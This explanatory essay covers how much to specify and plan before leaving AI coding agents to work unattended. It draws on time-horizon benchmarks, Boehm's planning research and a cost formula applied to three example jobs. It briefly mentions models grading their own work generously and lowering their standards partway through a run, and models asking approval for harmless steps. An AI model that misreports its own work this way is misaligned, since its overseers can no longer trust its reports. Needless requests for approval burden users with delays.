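# How much to specify and plan as AI agents become more capable

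## Handing a task to an AI agent and leaving it to work

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a code editor or a database client, reads the result, and repeats until the task ends. A chatbot instead gives one answer and waits for the user to reply. Programmers started using agents first, and most of the measurements still come from software work, though lawyers, recruiters and finance staff now use agents too.

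A person can give an AI agent a task in a sentence or in several pages, and may then leave it to work. An unattended run is the period when nobody is watching the agent or answering its questions. During the run, the agent has only what the person wrote and whatever it can find in the files and systems it can access. People who build and use agents disagree about how much to write beforehand, and the disagreement matters more now that some runs last for days.

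### What happens during a run

A model only reads and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions the model requests. The harness sends the model the instructions and a list of tools, and the model replies with, for example, a request to run the project's tests. The harness runs them, after getting a person's approval if the settings require it, then adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. A long run repeats this cycle thousands of times. Coding products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code come with a harness, so most users never build one.

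A model can take in only so much text at once, and a run of many hours produces more. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, a practitioner's survey of the field, adds that performance declines well before the text reaches the limit. The harness therefore has to summarise the record as it grows, or start a fresh session from notes. A fresh session has only what a person or the agent saved to a file. A goal stated only in the conversation loses some detail each time the harness summarises the record, because later summaries are built from earlier ones. Osmani regards this gradual loss as the most common reason that agents do things nobody asked for.

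Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* on OpenAI's developer website, described a run in which an agent was asked to build a design tool, a program for drawing an app's screens, starting from an empty folder. Choi first wrote a file listing the goals, what the tool did not need to do, hard limits on things like speed, the items to deliver and a "done when" list of checks. In the opening prompt, Choi told the agent to treat that file as the complete specification and to draw up a plan from it. The plan went into a second file as a series of milestones, each small enough to finish in one pass of the loop and each with its own test commands. A third file held working rules: follow the plan, keep changes small, run the checks after every milestone and fix any failure before moving on. The agent logged its progress and decisions in a fourth file, so that Choi could leave for hours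 and still reconstruct what had happened.

The agent then ran for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. The tool worked, and several people could edit a drawing together, go back to earlier versions and export the result, although Choi did not consider it "perfect or production-ready". This was a single demonstration, published by the company that makes the agent, and the agent started in an empty folder, where there was no existing work for its mistakes to damage.

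### The specification and the plan

Choi's first file is a specification, which states the result the person wants. The second is a plan for reaching it. Either the person or the agent can write the plan, and the agent can change it halfway without harm, for example by moving the sixth milestone before the fifth. But if the specification changes, the agent is building something else. Choi therefore wrote the first file to "freeze the target" and let the agent choose most of the route. Some teams go further and practise spec-driven development, in which people review a written specification before an agent writes any code.

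A specification has four parts: the goal, the context, the constraints and the success criteria. For a team moving its customer records from an old database to a new one, the goal is that every customer's record ends up in the new database and that staff can work from it. The context is the surrounding facts that affect how to reach the goal, such as that the billing program will keep reading the old database until the end of the quarter. Constraints limit what the agent may do along the way. In this case, it must not open the payment details or alter the old database. Success criteria are conditions that somebody can check, such as that both databases hold the same number of customers and that 500 randomly chosen records match in every field.

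If the team left any of these out, the agent would probably still produce something, filling the gap with a guess. When the guess concerns something that matters, the task is underspecified, and nobody is there to notice the guess during an unattended run.

Choi's file has headings for three of the four parts but not for context, which a project starting from an empty folder hardly needs. A team with a ten-year-old database has much more context to pass on, including what colleagues remember about why many of its columns exist. Osmani calls writing down success criteria in advance the single most valuable step for a long run. Models grade their own work generously, and an agent without fixed criteria can lower its standard partway through.

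### How long the runs have become

Osmani's survey collects some of the longest runs that companies have reported. In autumn 2025 Anthropic said that one of its Claude Sonnet models had coded for more than 30 hours in internal tests, and that one such run had produced an 11,000-line chat application. In April 2026 Google began offering a hosted service for agents that work for days at a time. Vendors pick such examples to impress, so the examples show what is possible but little about everyday use.

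Usage figures reflect ordinary work more closely. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of a random sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. A language model estimated these times from the transcripts, and OpenAI treats them as a rough guide. Use is far heavier inside OpenAI, where researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per person per day in October 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is about 46 hours of agent activity for each researcher's working day, much of it in parallel, so researchers could have watched only a fraction of it.

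### METR's time horizon

Running time is a poor measure of an agent's ability, since a slow agent can take all night to do something trivial. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed the usual measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing.

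To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful ones take. (For some tasks it relies on estimates.) It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

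The same curve gives horizons for higher success rates, which are much shorter. If, for illustration, *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Anyone about to leave an agent alone with something valuable would mostly want to know the 99% horizon. METR publishes the 80% horizon but cannot yet supply a 99% one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

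METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses two common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks near the horizon, so an agent does not have an even chance on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again on a task it always failed would have wasted money.

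The horizon has risen quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By then the horizon was becoming hard to measure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 test tasks that were eight hours or longer. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

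*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, 2026, presents a new version of the time-horizon test with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays figures from the news site The Information, gives the latest horizon as about one human working week, for models that include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the earlier long-run trend. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both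 are tenfold increases.

Who wrote the tasks matters more for planning. METR designed its standard tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, so the specification was complete before the agent began. The horizon measures how far an agent gets with a good specification, but doesn't show how it copes with a poor one. The November update added work that depends more on judgment, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

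### Success on work that people actually hand over

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete the tasks that its own researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that in October, agents working unaided completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded in 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs and failed in 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

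No one steps in to help an agent during an unattended run, though people have often done so when they could. An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

The horizon is about a working week on METR's tasks, but at OpenAI, agents succeed slightly less than half the time on a half-day task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, for an 80% success rate, the horizon expected from benchmark scores is 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. The benchmark horizon is extrapolated from other test scores, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but the gap is clearly large. Missing context probably explains part of the gap, since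 a researcher's request relies on months of shared history that a METR task doesn't need. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because real work is also harder to score and nobody has confirmed in advance that every request is possible. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the rise to 46% may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

### More specification or less

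Some people argue that better agents need less instruction before they are left to work, because they can infer more of what a person means and instructions written to help an older model become clutter for a newer one. Osmani cites a similar observation from Anthropic's engineers, who say that each part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated. For example, a model that once needed a separate planning step now plans without it. Others argue that better agents need more instruction, because they do more work before anyone checks it, so a wrong guess in the first hour can affect a whole night of work. People also trust better agents with systems where mistakes do more harm. Choi looks forward to Codex getting better at "capturing intent", but the 25-hour run still began with a long specification meant to keep the agent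 from building something "impressive but wrong".

How much to specify depends largely on the job, because extra detail is worth writing only if the mistakes it prevents matter more than the effort it takes. The team with the customer records has three jobs it could give to the same agent.

Job A is a small change, adding a second field for a phone number to the form on which staff enter new customers. A programmer makes the change with the agent while looking at the form. If the field turns up in the wrong place, the programmer says so, and the agent moves it in about a minute.

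Job B is to build the new service, the program staff will use to work with the new database. The agent builds it overnight, using a copy of the data, with no connection to the real system. A bad guess at eleven in the evening can spoil everything the agent builds afterwards. The team then loses a night, and probably the morning it takes to find out why, but the real records are unchanged.

Job C is the migration. The agent moves the live records while customers keep placing orders. If the old database marks closed accounts with a code that the agent takes to mean "active", several thousand former customers could receive an invoice before anyone on the team is awake. Rerunning the migration correctly would not unsend those invoices.

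## How to estimate how much planning a task deserves

Software teams faced this question long before they had agents. A team that started building too soon might spend months redoing work, and a team that planned for too long might deliver after its customers had gone elsewhere. Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the University of Southern California, reasoned that the right amount of planning minimizes the combined cost of planning and rework. The same reasoning applies to an agent's task, but with different numbers.

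### Boehm's sweet spot

In slides from 2002, the USC Center for Software Engineering explains how much to plan in terms of risk exposure, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A team that hardly plans has a high exposure to oversights and rework, which falls as it spends more time planning. But its exposure to losing customers to competitors grows, because it has nothing to sell while it plans. Adding the two exposures gives a U-shaped curve, with a "sweet spot" at its lowest point.

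Boehm estimated the curve for a project of more than 10 million lines of code. According to O'Reilly's *So How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, part of a book chapter by Boehm, the aim was to get the project's suppliers started quickly. If they started before the architecture (the overall structure of the program and how its parts fit together) was settled, they might deliver incompatible parts. If settling the architecture took too long, they might not have time to build their parts. Boehm used COCOMO II, a cost-estimation method based on data from 161 software projects, to work out how much rework tends to follow from different amounts of early work on architecture and risks. For each amount, Boehm added the planning time to the rework time.

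For a system of that size, spending 17% of the development time on architecture led to rework that took another 48%, for a total of 65%. Spending 30% on architecture cut the rework to 20% and the total to 50%. The total was lowest when architecture took about 37% of the time and stayed fairly flat between 30% and 50%, so planning somewhat too much added far less time than planning too little.

Smaller programs needed a smaller share of their total effort for planning. Waterman, Noble and Allan (2013), in *The Effect of Complexity and Value on Architecture Planning*, put Boehm's optimal share at about 20% for 100,000 lines of code and about 40% for 10 million. For 10,000 lines, Gulati (2021), in *How much time should you spend on Software Architecture?*, reads about 5% off Boehm's chart and concludes that small projects gain little from up-front design. Skimping on early work adds much more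 to the cost of a large project. Boehm, Valerdi and Honour (2008), in *The ROI of systems engineering*, compared projects with minimal and very thorough early work, adjusting for other influences on cost. The difference in cost was 18% for small projects and 92% for very large ones.

These percentages don't transfer directly to agents, because they are shares of development time from a period when people wrote all the code. If an agent builds in one night a program that would have taken a team ten weeks, twenty per cent of the building time shrinks from two weeks to about two hours. The team doesn't work out what it wants any faster, so the shape of Boehm's curve is a better guide than the percentages.

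Size is also only a rough guide to how much planning is worthwhile. Waterman and colleagues interviewed 32 people, most of them very experienced developers, about projects that ranged from air traffic control to online retail. They concluded that complexity affects planning much more directly than size does. The interviewees planned more when a system had to connect to many others, work with old software, combine several technologies or include parts that no existing product supplied. Job C, the migration of live customer records, might take only a few hundred lines of code, so on size alone it would hardly need a plan. But it involves an old database and a billing program that still reads it, and both are among the interviewees' reasons for planning more.

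### Whether late mistakes always cost more to fix

People often justify heavy planning by claiming that a mistake becomes far more expensive the longer it stays in a project. Another part of Boehm's O'Reilly chapter, *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, traces the evidence to 1970s studies of large projects at IBM, GTE, TRW and Bell Labs. In those studies, a change made after delivery cost about 100 times as much as one made while the team was still writing the requirements. If that ratio held for every job, teams should plan almost everything exhaustively.

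In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind the claim. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. For example, a 2004 report by Stecklein and colleagues listed nine sources of figures for the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data. The others included fictitious examples and a pen-and-paper exercise. Still, of 11 supposed laws of software engineering, the practitioners Menzies and colleagues surveyed agreed most with the one about the high cost of finding requirements errors late.

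They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time in minutes. For each defect, the logs recorded the stages at which it arose and was removed, and how long the removal took. A typical requirements defect took 13 minutes to fix if the team caught it while reviewing the requirements, 10 minutes when testing individual parts of the program, 33 minutes when testing the parts together and 24 minutes when testing the whole system. The largest rise in any median, and the only statistically significant one, was threefold, from 8 to 24 minutes, for planning errors that surfaced in tests of individual parts. Fix times at the 90th percentile were much longer, but they didn't grow a hundredfold either.

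The teams' quick late fixes don't show that a team can safely skip the careful early work that the hundredfold rule was supposed to encourage, because all of these teams had done that work. They used the Team Software Process, a method built around planning, checklists and reviews, and removed 44% of their defects before writing any code. Most of the projects were also small, with a median of about 4,200 lines. Menzies and colleagues divided the time for each review or test evenly among the defects it turned up, which hides any single defect that took much longer than the others. They accept that the rule may still hold for very large systems and for software that needs unusually high assurance.

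The data also end at delivery, so the study is a reasonable guide to Job B, where the agent works on a copy of the data and a mistake takes only time to find and repair. It doesn't cover the worst outcome of Job C, in which former customers receive invoices. Repairing the code might also take 24 minutes in that case, but that time would be the smallest part of the loss. No single multiplier covers every job, so a team has to estimate the consequences of a late mistake for each one.

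### A formula for planning time

A simple formula shows how the estimates fit together. It is an illustration, with round numbers that nobody has measured.

Suppose a person plans for *p* hours before the run. Each hour costs *c*, which covers the person's time and any cost of starting later. Without planning, the specification has *m* gaps that matter, meaning gaps that the agent would fill with a wrong and costly guess. Planning finds these gaps at a rate *k*, and each one that remains causes an average loss of *L*. Leaving aside the fee for running the agent, the expected cost is

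$$C(p) = cp + m e^{-kp} L$$

The first term is the cost of planning and the second is the expected loss from the gaps that remain. These correspond to Boehm's two exposures. The factor *e*<sup>−*kp*</sup> is the share of gaps still open after *p* hours. If *k* is 0.5, each hour of planning closes about 39% of the remaining gaps, so the first hour closes the most. If a task starts with two gaps, on average 1.2 remain after one hour, 0.7 after two hours and 0.3 after four.

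The derivative shows how the cost changes as planning continues:

$$\frac{dC}{dp} = c - kmLe^{-kp}$$

The cost is lowest where this equals zero, which is the point at which a little more planning costs exactly as much as it saves. Solving for *p* gives the best planning time:

$$p^* = \frac{\ln(kmL/c)}{k}$$

Planning initially saves *kmL* dollars per hour. If that is below *c*, planning costs more than it saves from the first minute, so the best planning time is zero.

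Because of the logarithm, the answer changes slowly. With *k* at 0.5, doubling the loss per gap adds about 1.4 hours of planning, whether the loss rises from $500 to $1,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. A team that misjudges the loss by a factor of two will still get a usable answer.

### What the three jobs deserve

For all three jobs, let an hour of planning cost $100, let *k* be 0.5 and let there be two gaps that matter.

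In Job A, an agent adds a phone-number field to a form while a programmer watches. A wrong guess takes about a minute to correct, but even if it cost $50, or half an hour of the programmer's time, *kmL* would be $50 an hour. Planning costs $100 an hour, so Job A doesn't deserve any. The programmer should type the request and look at the result.

In Job B, a wrong guess wastes a night and perhaps the following morning, a loss estimated at $600, or six hours of staff time. An essay on specifications for agents, published by O'Reilly, points out that people tend to forget this loss when they praise short prompts. A short prompt starts the work at once, but someone then has to review the output, explain what they meant, ask for changes, rerun the tests and find the next gap. With *L* at $600, the formula gives 3.6 hours of planning. This lowers the expected cost from $1,200 with no planning to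 about $560, including $360 for the planning.

Job C has the same $600 of rework, plus a 5% chance that a gap causes a $100,000 loss through wrong invoices, refunds and lost customers. The average loss per gap is $600 + 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,600, so the job deserves 8.1 hours of planning, or a full working day. Planning cuts the expected cost from $11,200 to about $1,000.

Job C deserves only a little over twice as much planning as Job B, even though its loss per gap is more than nine times as large, because planning turns up so few gaps in the later hours. After 8.1 hours, an average of 0.04 gaps remain, so the chance of the $100,000 loss is about 1 in 560.

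The curve for Job C is lopsided, like Boehm's. Planning for four hours too little raises the expected cost by about $880, while planning for four hours too much raises it by about $230. A team that is unsure how long to plan a job like this should therefore plan for longer.

Urgent tasks deserve less planning, because *c* includes the cost of waiting. If a deadline added $200 to the cost of each hour of delay, an hour of planning would cost $300, and Job B would deserve 1.4 hours instead of 3.6. Waterman and colleagues similarly found that value to the customer can matter more than total development cost when teams decide how much to design up front.

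A team can apply the same logic without the formula by asking whether the next hour of planning is worth its cost. At $100 an hour, another hour on Job B is worthwhile if it has at least a one-in-six chance of finding a $600 gap, so an hour that finds nothing is a fair sign that the team can stop. For Job C, a one-in-56 chance is enough, so one fruitless hour is a poor reason to stop. For Job A, an hour of planning would have to find both of the job's gaps just to break even.

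### What changes with a better agent

A better agent guesses right more often. If that reduces the number of gaps that matter from 2 to 0.5, Job B deserves only 0.8 hours of planning, which saves about $20 compared with no planning. People who say that better agents need less instruction are largely right about jobs like this one. But with the same improvement, Job C still deserves 5.3 hours of planning, which saves about $2,070.

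Better agents also make rework cheaper, since they find and repair their own mistakes faster. Suppose the agent still makes two wrong guesses, but the rework for each costs $150 instead of $600. Job B again falls to 0.8 hours, because the formula depends only on the product of *m* and *L*. Job C falls only from 8.1 hours to 7.9, because almost all of its expected loss comes from the invoices, and repairing the code faster doesn't reduce that loss.

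As agents' time horizon has grown, however, users have handed over more work at once. Suppose the better agent takes on a job large enough to again have two gaps that matter, each of which would waste $2,400 of work. That job deserves 6.4 hours of planning, more than Job B needed with the weaker agent. Checking the work more often would reduce the loss from each gap.

A better agent can also help with the planning, for example by reading the old code and listing what the specification leaves open. If this doubles *k* to 1, planning time falls from 3.6 hours to 2.5 for the original Job B and from 8.1 hours to 4.7 for Job C. Job B's total expected cost falls from about $560 to $350. Both jobs also end up with fewer gaps.

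| Job | Gaps that matter (*m*) | Rate of finding them (*k*) | Loss per gap (*L*) | Best planning time | Expected cost with no planning | Expected cost with best planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: form field | 2 | 0.5 | $50 | none | $100 | $100 |
| B: new service | 2 | 0.5 | $600 | 3.6 hours | $1,200 | $558 |
| C: live migration | 2 | 0.5 | $5,600 | 8.1 hours | $11,200 | $1,005 |
| B, better agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | $600 | 0.8 hours | $300 | $281 |
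| C, better agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | $5,600 | 5.3 hours | $2,800 | $728 |
| Larger job, better agent | 2 | 0.5 | $2,400 | 6.4 hours | $4,800 | $836 |
| B, agent helps find gaps | 2 | 1 | $600 | 2.5 hours | $1,200 | $348 |

A more capable agent may make fewer irreversible mistakes, such as sending wrong invoices, but each one does as much harm as before. In Job C, planning remains worthwhile until the agent makes only 1/56 as many wrong guesses as the original agent, or about one in every 28 migrations. In Job B, it stops being worthwhile at one-sixth as many.

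### Where the formula can mislead

The formula adds up the losses from each gap, which assumes that they occur separately. In Job B, two wrong guesses might spoil the same night's work, and the team would lose $600 only once. If the number of gaps varies at random around an average of two, the best planning time is then 2.3 hours, which saves only about $7 compared with no planning, because closing one gap achieves little when the other would have ruined the night anyway. But the second mistake may come to light only after the agent has repaired the first, and fixing it would then take another night. In that case, adding the losses is correct. The true figure for Job B probably lies somewhere between. For Job C, counting shared losses only once barely changes the best planning time, from 8.1 hours to 8.0, because its planning leaves so few gaps that two rarely occur together.

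The formula also assigns every gap the same average loss, but in practice a few gaps usually cause most of the loss. *The ROI of Systems Engineering* reports data in which 20% of the defects accounted for 80% of the rework cost. At the technology company TRW, one team designed a network operating system for normal conditions and overlooked a requirement that it keep working when a processor failed. The team discovered this only during system testing, after building a lot of software on the faulty design. On another project, the team assumed that nearly all messages would be short, but the system also had to carry messages of over a million characters.

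The formula would still work with unequal losses if planning found every kind of gap equally fast. But in both of those projects, the gap that caused the large loss concerned an unusual case, and people tend to plan for the usual ones first. If planning finds the gaps in Job C at half the assumed rate, the job deserves 13.3 hours of planning instead of 8.1. The team may do better to reorder its questions than to add those hours. It could ask about closed accounts, duplicate customers and a migration that fails halfway before discussing how ordinary records should look.

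The rate of finding gaps, *k*, probably also falls as jobs grow. Boehm found that the best share of work to spend on planning rose from about 5% to about 40% as programs grew. With a fixed *k*, that share shrinks instead, because doubling the size of a job adds only a few hours of planning. A likely explanation is that an hour of planning covers a smaller part of a large program and so finds a smaller share of its gaps. If *k* halves for the larger job in the table, the planning time rises from 6.4 hours to 9.9. The 6.4 hours is therefore probably too low, and the formula is safer for comparing jobs of similar size.

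Some gaps can't be found by planning. Staff may not know that they need to search for customers by delivery address until they try the new service and find that they can't. If one of Job B's two gaps is like this, the planning time falls to 2.2 hours, and an expected loss of $600 remains however long the team plans. The next hour would be better spent on a quick trial version. Plans can also go out of date. Some of the people Waterman and colleagues interviewed worked under tax or pharmaceutical rules that changed several times a year. A detailed plan for next spring may be wasted effort in such a business.

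These differences in what planning can find explain much of the advice in the essay published by O'Reilly. The essay recommends more detailed specifications for data transformations and connections between programs, where a team can state the right answer in advance and test for it. For exploratory work, such as comparing possible designs, it recommends less detail about the outcome, together with firm rules about what must not happen. It also recommends more detail where several agents pass work to one another, because an agent that receives a mistake treats it as fact and builds on it, which raises the loss per gap in the formula.

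Time spent planning can also add gaps, which the formula doesn't allow for. A specification may contradict itself, or precisely state something its writer didn't mean. The essay warns that old plans, outdated design notes and partly valid examples make it hard for an agent to tell which text still applies. It recommends reviewing the specification before any agent starts work, and deleting descriptions of the code once the code exists. Time spent checking or shortening the specification therefore also counts as planning.

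The formula also assumes the losses are known. A team can estimate the loss from rework by counting the wrong guesses that mattered in its last few runs and the hours each took to fix. It has no such record for a disaster that has never happened, so the 5% in Job C is a guess. The logarithm limits the effect of a bad guess, so the job deserves 5.5 hours of planning at 1% and 10.7 at 20%. A more serious problem is that the formula treats a 5% chance of losing $100,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $5,000. That is reasonable for a large company, which runs so many such jobs that the losses average out. But for a small firm that would go bankrupt after losing $100,000, even the one-in-560 chance that remains after a day of planning may be too high. Such a firm would do better to reduce the possible loss, for instance with a tested backup, than to keep adding hours of planning.

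## Which instructions newer models no longer need

Earlier models often strayed during long tasks, so people wrote instructions that spelled out every step. OpenAI and Anthropic now advise their customers to delete much of that text, partly because some of it makes newer models perform worse. This advice mostly concerns instructions about how to reach a result. The tests behind it barely examine how much people should still write about the result itself.

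### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to describe the outcome, success criteria, constraints and available context, then let the model choose how to get there. It reserves words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for requirements that hold in every case, such as a safety rule or a field that every answer must contain. For decisions that depend on judgment, such as when to look for more information, it prefers rules that state a condition, such as searching again only if a required fact is still missing. OpenAI's *Model guidance* also advises developers who move to GPT-5.5 to start from a fresh baseline rather than treat it as a drop-in replacement for an older model.

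OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts (the text a product's maker places before every user's request) raised coding agents' scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal tests. They also cut the cost by 33–67% and the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and gives neither the number of runs nor the actual scores. The results are a good reason to try trimming prompts, but other teams can't reliably predict their own gains from them.

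According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026), the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. For example, Anthropic had instructed the agent to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. It replaced this with an instruction to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code.

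Anthropic moved some of the missing text elsewhere. Its guidance on reviewing code and checking work is now in skills, which are files of instructions that the agent opens only when a task needs them, and the instructions for using each tool are now in that tool's description. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates how much guidance the agent can do without.

Customers' own files need the same treatment. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower the quality of Fable 5's output. It also finds that one brief instruction to be selective steers the model as effectively as a list of every unwanted habit.

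### How an extra instruction does harm

Some rules are right for most tasks but not all. Anthropic's old rule about comments also applied to users who wanted detailed comments and to code too intricate to explain in a single line. Anthropic accepted those exceptions while its models wrote many incorrect comments. Once a model can judge each case well, the rule still does harm in the exceptional cases and does little good in the others.

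Rules can also clash, because an agent gets instructions from the system prompt, skills, the user's request and standing instructions. Standing instructions are files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that an agent reads at the start of every task in a project. When Anthropic's staff read records of their own work with Claude Code, they found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user meant, but had to think harder.

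According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models but is also more sensitive to text in skills and standing instructions, and conflicting guidance there can make it pause early. If Astra paused at eleven in the evening during Job B, the overnight build, the team would lose the night. OpenAI strongly recommends searching these files for text that could cause a pause, and stating which instructions take priority.

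Anthropic found that examples of how to use a tool confined its newest models to similar uses. But its *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. The finding and the advice are compatible if people give examples only where they want the model to imitate them closely.

An instruction written to correct an older model's weakness can make a newer model overcorrect. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work unprompted, so an old reminder to verify everything can make it check too much, which adds time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra writes concisely by default, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests revisiting lines such as "be concise". Repeating an instruction can have a similar effect. If a prompt tells GPT-5.6 to "ask first" in several places, the model may request approval for harmless steps.

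The evidence is weaker for the common worry that irrelevant text distracts a model from the lines that matter. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which the agent had to follow one trivial rule: begin every function (a named block of code) with a particular comment. McMillan tried lengthening the file that contained the rule from 25 lines to 500, moving the rule within the file, and adding a second file that contradicted it. None of these changes made a detectable difference to how often the agent followed the rule. However, the odds that it did so fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. Length alone therefore seems a poor explanation for why agents ignore instructions, though irrelevant text might still distract them from a subtler rule, and McMillan did not measure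 the quality of the code.

### Job B written two ways

For Job B, a prescriptive instruction might read:

> Read every file of the old customer program. List its screens. Build the search page first, then the edit page, then the reports page. ALWAYS put each page in its own file. ALWAYS write a comment above every function. NEVER change a page once its tests pass. Run the full test suite after every edit. Think through all possible errors before you start each page.

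An outcome-first version of the same job might read:

> Build a service that lets staff find, view and edit customer records in the new database. They use it while customers wait on the phone, so speed matters more than appearance. The job is done when a search by name, phone number or order number finds the right customer within two seconds in all 200 test cases, two people who edit the same record at once cannot overwrite each other's changes unnoticed, and staff can export the monthly report in its current format. Work only on the copy of the data, and never open the payment details. Do not change the database structure, because the migration depends on it. Choose the design and the order of work yourself, and record any assumption that would be hard to reverse.

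The rewrite is twice as long, even though it leaves out two instructions. One is the order of work, which the agent can choose. The other is the rule against changing a page whose tests already pass, which would sometimes be wrong, because the agent has to change the search page if the reports page exposes a fault in it. The rewrite adds information that only the team has, such as that customers are waiting on the phone. Without that information, an agent could follow every instruction in the first version and still deliver a search that takes ten seconds.

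### Tests of standing instructions

Independent researchers have mostly studied standing instruction files, which more than 60,000 public projects now contain. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. The agents attempted each task without a file and with a model-generated one. For the lesser-known projects, they also attempted each task with the developers' file.

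Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% and raised the cost by 20% in the popular projects. In the others, they lowered the success rate by 2% and raised the cost by 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and the cost by up to 19%. Chance could easily explain each of these changes in success, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

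The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. But descriptions of a project's layout did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting such files to what an agent cannot find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

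Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a similar lack of effect in 288 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. With a context file in the prompt, Claude succeeded in 55.6% of runs, compared with 53.3% without it, and GPT-5.5 in 56.9%, compared with 58.8%. With only 17 tasks, the experiment would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. The near misses Khatri read are more informative, because the agents had failed at design and exact logic, which no file of facts about the project would have fixed.

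One file did change how Claude worked. It included a warning that the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45, although this comparison covers only five tasks. Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, in which standing instructions shortened runs and reduced how much text agents wrote. Whether such a file saves or wastes money probably depends on its contents.

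Agents follow many standing instructions less reliably than they use a named tool. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked agents' changes to real projects against the instructions in those projects' files. On average, GitHub's Copilot complied 66.0% of the time, Claude Code 52.2% and OpenAI's Codex 51.2%. Most of the checking programs were lenient, so the true rates may well be lower.

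None of these studies tested the same files on both older and newer models, so they don't show whether standing instructions lost their value as models improved or whether many of them never had much.

### How many instructions a model can follow at once

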